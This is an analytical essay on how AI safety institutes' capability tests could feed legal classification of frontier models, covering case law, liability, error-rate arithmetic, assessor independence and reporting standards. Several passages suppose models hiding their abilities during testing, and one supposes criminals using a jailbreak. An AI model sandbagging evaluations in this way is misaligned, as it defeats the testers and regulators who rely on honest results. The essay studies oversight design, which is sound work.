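In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice struck down a Commission decision that relied on a group of experts. The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and asked not to pay customs duty. The Commission refused because the experts thought a European company made an equivalent instrument. The Court found no evidence that the experts knew enough about the university's field. It also found that the university had had no chance to put its case to the Commission, and that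 the Commission's reasons were inadequate. The Court said that careful and impartial examination matters even more where an institution has wide discretion.

If the Commission designated Larch because UK AISI had reported three takeovers in ten attempts, it could not rely on a press release alone. It would have to know which version the testers used, how large the computing budget was and whether anything had gone wrong with the range. It would also have to invite the developer's comments and explain why it found the report convincing.

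Secrecy could make such a decision hard to defend. The second *Kadi* case (2013) concerned a man whose assets the EU had frozen because he was on a United Nations list. The Court of Justice held that if the authorities can't produce their secret evidence, judges must decide using only what they have been shown. If UK AISI refused to give the Commission its transcripts, or the US government objected to their release, the Commission might lose in court even if the original finding was sound.

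The Commission also has to make the decision itself. In *Meroni* (1958), the High Authority, the Commission's forerunner, had let two private bodies run a levy that subsidised imported scrap metal, and said it adopted their figures without adding anything. The Court ruled that an institution can delegate clearly defined executive tasks but not a wide discretion. In 2014 the Court gave EU agencies somewhat more room, but a foreign institute is a harder case because EU judges have no power over it.

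The Commission can read and weigh UK AISI's report without delegating its decision. It would come much closer to delegation if it designated every model that UK AISI said was dangerous. It could safely treat the three takeovers as facts, but it would have to decide for itself whether they amount to high-impact capabilities under the AI Act.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose the American centre tests Larch and finds that it can't complete an attack. The developer releases Larch widely, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital. The hospital could try to sue the criminals, the developer or the US government. The criminals probably can't pay or can't be found.

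Americans can sue the federal government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but one of the Act's exceptions covers discretionary functions, meaning choices that involve judgement about public policy. *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) concerned a baby who caught polio from a vaccine that one federal agency had licensed and another had approved for release. The Supreme Court asked whether a law or policy had required the officials to take a specific action. If so, they had no discretion and the exception didn't apply. If they had a choice, the exception applied only if that kind of choice could involve policy judgement.

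The family could therefore pursue its claim that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the required test data. But in *Varig Airlines* (1984), the Court had rejected claims over a fatal fire on an aircraft that federal officials had certified. The Court treated the officials' decision to rely on spot checks as a matter of policy.

The hospital's case looks more like *Varig Airlines*. No law specifies how many attempts the centre must run or how much computing it must allow, so a court would probably treat these as policy choices. If a binding protocol required 59 attempts and the testers ran ten, the hospital could argue from *Berkovitz*. Binding protocols would make test results more reliable, but they would expose the government to more lawsuits, which may make agencies reluctant to adopt them.

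Another exception bars claims that arise from misrepresentation, including careless misstatements. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple who overpaid for a house after relying on a faulty government appraisal recovered nothing. A company that bought Larch because of the centre's report would be in a similar position. The hospital might avoid this exception because it never relied on the report, but it would still have to show that the testers owed it a duty of care.

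English law also distinguishes between financial loss and physical harm. In *Reeman v Department of Transport* (1997), a buyer relied on a safety certificate that a government surveyor had carelessly issued for a fishing boat, which turned out to be unstable and almost worthless. The Court of Appeal rejected the buyer's claim because the certificate was meant to keep people safe at sea, not to protect buyers' money. A year later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the same court held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed.

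A British bank that lost money after relying on a UK AISI report would therefore have a weak claim, especially since the institute refuses to call any system safe. An injured patient would have a somewhat stronger claim, but UK AISI does not authorise the use of any system, whereas the aircraft inspector had allowed a particular aircraft to fly. English courts also rarely hold a public body responsible for harm that criminals cause.

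In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a German patient sued a private certifier that had checked the quality system of a French breast implant maker. The company had secretly filled implants with industrial silicone. The Court of Justice held that such certifiers have no general duty to make surprise inspections or test implants themselves, but must act if they have evidence that a product may break the rules. National law decides whether they owe patients compensation, and Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim later that year.

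European law gave TÜV Rheinland a defined role in deciding whether the implants could go on sale, but no law gives UK AISI such a role for AI models. If a future law did, the TÜV case suggests that the institute would have to follow up warning signs. For example, if a tester noticed that a model seemed to be hiding its ability, the institute could not simply record a low score.

As things stand, the hospital's best hope of compensation is the developer. If the hospital can't show that the developer was at fault, it or its insurer bears the loss.

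### Could a good result help the developer?

If the hospital sued the developer for negligence, it would help the developer to show that it had submitted Larch to independent testers, given them enough access and fixed what they found. These steps would be evidence of reasonable care. But obeying a safety regulation doesn't usually settle the question in an American court, and neither does following industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, although most of the industry didn't have them. A voluntary test should carry less weight than compliance with a binding rule.

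The test also has to cover the model and the kind of harm in the case. A favourable report on an earlier checkpoint, or on biology when the harm came from hacking, would do little to help the developer. The hospital's lawyers would ask how many attempts the testers made and whether the model's results were still improving when they stopped. If secrecy rules kept the testers from answering, a judge or jury might give the report little weight.

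An unfavourable report could do the developer much more damage. If UK AISI had told the developer about a jailbreak that the criminals later used, the developer could hardly say that the danger was unforeseeable. Some lawyers might advise a client to avoid testing for this reason, though refusing an institute's offer to test could look just as bad in court.

Reasonable care will matter less in some European cases, because the EU's Product Liability Directive does not require a person injured by a defective product to prove negligence. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but a report from one institute that found no defect would be weak evidence of this, because another tester might have found it.

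A developer also could not easily hold a government to an earlier favourable finding, such as one from tests before a model's release. American courts very rarely bind the government to its officials' assurances. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a man lost disability benefits after following wrong official advice, and the Supreme Court would not make the government pay. British and EU law protect some expectations that officials create, but only if the officials made a clear promise. A report that a model failed ten attempts at a task is not a promise about how the government will act if a later attempt succeeds.

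## How could a classification rule use an institute's findings?

A classification rule that uses an institute's findings has to set out in advance how each result will affect a model's tier. The rule can treat a finding as advice, one piece of evidence, a trigger, or a decisive test. In the strictest form of trigger, a finding that a model has the dangerous capability puts it in the upper tier until its developer proves that it belongs lower.

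| Rule | Accuracy needed | Access needed | Appeal needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Modest | Voluntary | A chance to correct the draft | The developer ignores the finding and nobody finds out |
| Weighed evidence | Error rates known roughly | Enough to explain how the testers got the result | Written reasons that someone can review | The decision-maker explains away any result |
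| Presumed upper tier | Few false alarms | Guaranteed before release | A quick review by people who didn't run the test | Developers avoid the test, or the review drags on |
| Decisive test | Few false alarms and few misses | Compulsory, with permission to train the model | A full review of the test itself | Every flaw in the test becomes a wrong classification |

When findings are only advisory, testers can share an unfinished result or a hunch they couldn't defend in court, and the developer can look into it the same day. Once a finding has consequences, testers have reason to hold it back until they are sure.

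A duty to weigh the evidence at least requires someone to read the report and respond to it. But it is much easier for a reviewer to check that reasons were given than to check whether they are good. OpenAI already lists outside tests among the factors it considers before making its "holistic judgment", and that kind of judgment could lead to almost any decision.

A presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model's weights, its training records and the engineers who know it best. However, a developer can avoid triggering the rule by never submitting its model for testing. The rule could presume that untested models belong in the upper tier too, but a model might then be presumed upper-tier only because an institute had a backlog or another government withheld the model, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026. Letting an approved private tester stand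 in for the institute would partly solve this.

If a test result alone is to decide a model's classification, the institutes will need far better tests than they have now. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says that widening a test from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variance. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train for the test. If the test is secret, they would have little basis for an appeal. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained in a post on X, quoted by Breaking Defense, that the NSA uses a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

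### The cost of being wrong

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that Larch, the imaginary model from earlier examples, has a certain dangerous capability. The institute's test detects the capability 80% of the time when a model has it, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when a model doesn't.

Among 1,000 models like Larch, 200 would have the capability and 800 would not. The test would detect the capability in 160 of the 200 and miss it in 40. It would wrongly flag 40 of the 800 and clear 760. In total, 200 models would test positive, of which 160 (80%) would have the capability, and 800 would test negative, of which 40 (5%) would have it.

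Now suppose some models hide their ability, and the detection rate falls to 40%. The test misses 120 dangerous models, so about 14% of its 880 negative results are wrong.

Whether 5% or 14% is low enough depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model widely does ten times as much harm as needlessly restricting a safe one. If the chance that Larch is dangerous is p, the expected harm is 10p from release and 1 − p from restriction. Restriction does less expected harm when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The same negative result therefore justifies releasing Larch if the test detects 80% of dangerous models, but not if it detects 40%. An official could not tell from the score alone which detection rate was correct.

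Larch's 20% is above the line before any test, so officials with no other information should restrict it. Restricting all 1,000 models would produce a loss of 800 units, one for each safe model. A decisive test with 80% detection would reduce the loss to 440 units: 400 from the 40 dangerous models it lets through and 40 from false alarms. With 40% detection, the loss would be 1,240 units, so a decisive test that models can fool would be worse than no test. On these numbers, the test has to detect more than 62% of dangerous models before a negative result is good enough for release.

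The same arithmetic shows how hard it should be to rebut a presumption. After a positive result, the odds that Larch is dangerous are four to one, and its developer has to bring them below one to ten. To do that, the developer needs evidence that is at least 40 times as likely to appear if Larch lacks the capability as if it has it. A negative result on a repeat test is only 4.75 times as likely (95% if Larch lacks the capability, 20% if it has it), so the developer would need three in a row. This assumes the repeats are independent, but a model that hid its ability once would probably do so again.

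The developer might instead prove that the positive result was a mistake, for example because the testers had left a password in an open file. That would only return Larch's chance to 20%, which is still above the line. To fall below the line, Larch would also have to pass a sound retest, which would lower the chance to 5%. A good appeal procedure would therefore offer a new test as well as a hearing.

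The result depends on how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong restriction. If it were only five times as bad, the threshold would be about 17%, and Larch could be released after a negative result from either version of the test. If it were twenty times as bad, the threshold would be just under 5%, and a negative result from either version would not be enough. Real decisions also have more than two options, and a staged release to vetted customers may make both kinds of mistake less harmful.

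### Who should set the threshold, run the test and decide

Testers can estimate how often their test misses a dangerous model, but they have no special authority to decide how many needless restrictions are acceptable to prevent one disaster. Elected officials, or a regulator answerable to them, should make that political choice. The final decision on a model's classification also needs information about safeguards and customers, which both groups may lack.

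Dividing the work also has a practical benefit. If one party sets the threshold, measures the model and announces the class, it can adjust any of the three to get the answer it wants, or make an honest mistake that nobody else can notice.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu makes this objection to Executive Order 14409, arguing that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. This slightly overstates the director's formal power. Under the order, the Treasury and CISA share the job of building the benchmark with the NSA, and the director must consult other officials about which models meet it. But consulting them doesn't mean the model is tested again, and if the NSA's testers set it up badly, an official who sees only the score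 is unlikely to find out.

Liu wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres work mainly for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would test. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

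The centres would be independent of the developers, but much less so of the NSA, which belongs to the department that would appoint them. Liu counts their existing work for the agencies as an advantage. It would help them start quickly, but a centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* instead proposes a new centre under the Commerce Department. That centre would be further from the NSA and could recruit from the same pool as industry, which CAISSI can hardly do on its present budget.

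One objection to Liu's plan is that another assessor would cause delays. Trump's order promises that the best technology will be "deployed rapidly", and the government gets at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. Liu accepts that her plan would take time and money but considers both manageable, because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. She is probably right if the centre works alongside the NSA from the first day. If it started only after the NSA had finished, it could use up the whole period, and a developer would have good reason to complain.

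The other reply is that the benchmark must stay secret, since every extra person who knows it might leak it. This argument is weak against centres that already do classified work, but stronger against publishing the tests. Jake Taylor, who helped to set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST, wants the American centre to publish some of its evaluations alongside the classified ones (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). He points out that the algorithms protecting federal systems are public and that people trust them partly for that reason.

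The comparison with cryptography is imperfect. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, but test questions lose much of their value once developers can train on the answers. Taylor's argument is a good one for publishing methods, error rates and the kinds of task tested, but a weaker one for publishing the tasks themselves. He suggests starting with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic material, and having federal agencies ask for evidence from the public tests when they buy AI systems. Such purchasing rules would give the tests some force without a licensing law.

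### Lessons from cloud computing and aircraft

Liu's model for the final decision is FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US federal agencies. It began in 2011 so that agencies could share one security review instead of each doing its own. In its guidance, FedRAMP tells agencies to presume that an assessment is adequate for their use as long as the provider keeps up the required monitoring. Under the U.S. Code, an agency's head can still ask for more where there is a "demonstrable need". These two limits make the presumption sensible on paper.

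FedRAMP's review process worked badly for GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP's reviewers began asking in 2020 for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data, and never got the detail they wanted. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the talks in October 2023. A new director restarted the review the following summer. His team examined only two of the service's many parts and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the service anyway in December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and stands by its products.

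Agencies could use GCC High during the review, so each month of delay helped Microsoft and made refusal harder. If a rule presumes the upper tier during a review, delay instead hurts the developer, which loses sales until it supplies the evidence. When the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026, the company had engineers in Washington within days and the model was back in under three weeks. That case involved a much narrower question than the security of a whole cloud service, so the speeds aren't directly comparable, but the incentives did differ. The rule also needs a deadline for reviewers, because without one they could leave a harmless model restricted for months.

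Microsoft also hired and paid the firms that assessed its service. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two of them, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted they couldn't get the information needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on criticism confidentially if they were unwilling to put it in their reports, which suggests officials knew the reports might be too favorable. The agency that houses FedRAMP says the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet its standards.

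ProPublica's follow-up article on the lessons for AI argues that FedRAMP authorised the service partly because it lacked the resources to carry on. FedRAMP's annual budget is now $10 million, the same as CAISSI's.

American aircraft regulators let a manufacturer's own staff do much of the certifying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing eventually certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems.

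AI developers currently choose their own tiers, so they have even more freedom than Boeing had. Brundage and colleagues conclude that assessors should be independent, and that a regulator without its own experts can end up approving whatever the company decided. An agency that sets tiers could face the same problem if it handed all the testing to research centres or private firms, so it would still need a few people who could run the test themselves and recognise a bad one.

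### What private auditors could add

Brundage and colleagues want a large private industry of AI auditors. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, though the paper says the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Several of its authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they would probably benefit from the market they recommend, but their account of that market's problems is quite frank.

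Private auditors could examine what institutes mostly don't, such as a company's decision-making, its security against theft and the models it uses only internally. They could check that the product on sale matches the checkpoint the institute tested. They can also pay higher salaries than a ministry. But they usually lack classified knowledge of attackers, so they are poorly placed to set up the national security tests.

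The main weakness of paid auditors is that they depend on their clients. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but admit that an auditor may still fear losing the next contract. Other industries treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist AI auditor would find it difficult to stay below that because there are so few leading developers. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. Leading American developers promised in the White House Accord to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but that doesn't make evaluators less dependent on them.

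A public body could choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers, which would remove the most obvious pressure on the auditor. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a standards body that the leading developers would fund. Taylor objects that this places the measurement inside the institutions being measured. That problem would be more serious if the companies could cut the body's funding or choose its staff.

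Liability may also lead auditors to refuse the most dangerous systems, where an outside check is most useful, because auditors are small compared with the damage a model might do. Brundage and colleagues support carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. They also want a body to audit the auditors, as the United States has had for financial auditing since the Enron scandal. They suggest that this body could have a second auditor repeat some of the work. An institute would be a natural choice for the second auditor, since repeating a sample of tests takes fewer staff than running them all.

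### What a usable report would state

None of these rules will work if the decision-maker receives only a score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They wrote it mainly for developers' own reports, but most of it suits an institute's report on cyber capability just as well. Together with the work on auditing, it suggests seven things that a report used for classification should contain.

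| Item | What the report would state |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact version tested, with its tools and settings, and any known difference from the version for release |
| Access | What the developer provided and what it refused, such as permission to train the model or see its reasoning |
| Effort | Staff time, computing budget, number of attempts, and whether results were still improving at the end |
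| Uncertainty | The range of success rates compatible with the result, and estimates of how often the test misses or gives a false alarm |
| Safeguards tested | Which safeguards were on, which ones the testers attacked, and for how long |
| Limits | What the testers left out, what would change their conclusion, and any disagreement among them |
| Expiry | A date, and the changes that would end the report's validity sooner |

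The core of such a report on Larch might fit in a few lines. The testers gave the March checkpoint ten attempts at one undefended network, with safeguards off and 100 million tokens per attempt. The checkpoint took over the network three times, and its results were still improving when the testers stopped. They couldn't train the model and didn't test it against live defenders. The findings lapse after six months or at the next update, whichever comes first.

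McCaslin and colleagues also want a report to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and whether the testers set those conditions before testing began. Otherwise, testers could decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the model's results. The standard also covers how much time there was to interpret the results before release. This would be useful to a court or a regulator, because a report that arrived the night before a launch probably had little effect on the launch.

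Some details would be too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give such details from their reports to an independent body, such as an institute, which then vouches for them publicly. An institute couldn't credibly vouch for its own report, so another organisation with clearance would have to do it. Liu's research centres could do this even if they never ran a test.

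The expiry is the hardest item to write. Brundage and colleagues would let an assessment lapse automatically once its assumptions stop being true, but they note that there is no agreement on how large a change in a model should require a new assessment. Positive results also stay valid longer than negative ones. A successful attack remains proof of what that version can do, although better defences may later make it less dangerous. A negative result loses value even if the developer changes nothing, because users keep finding better ways to draw out the model's abilities. A rule could therefore let negative results lapse after a few months and keep positive ones in force until a new test or a change in the model gives a reason to revisit them.
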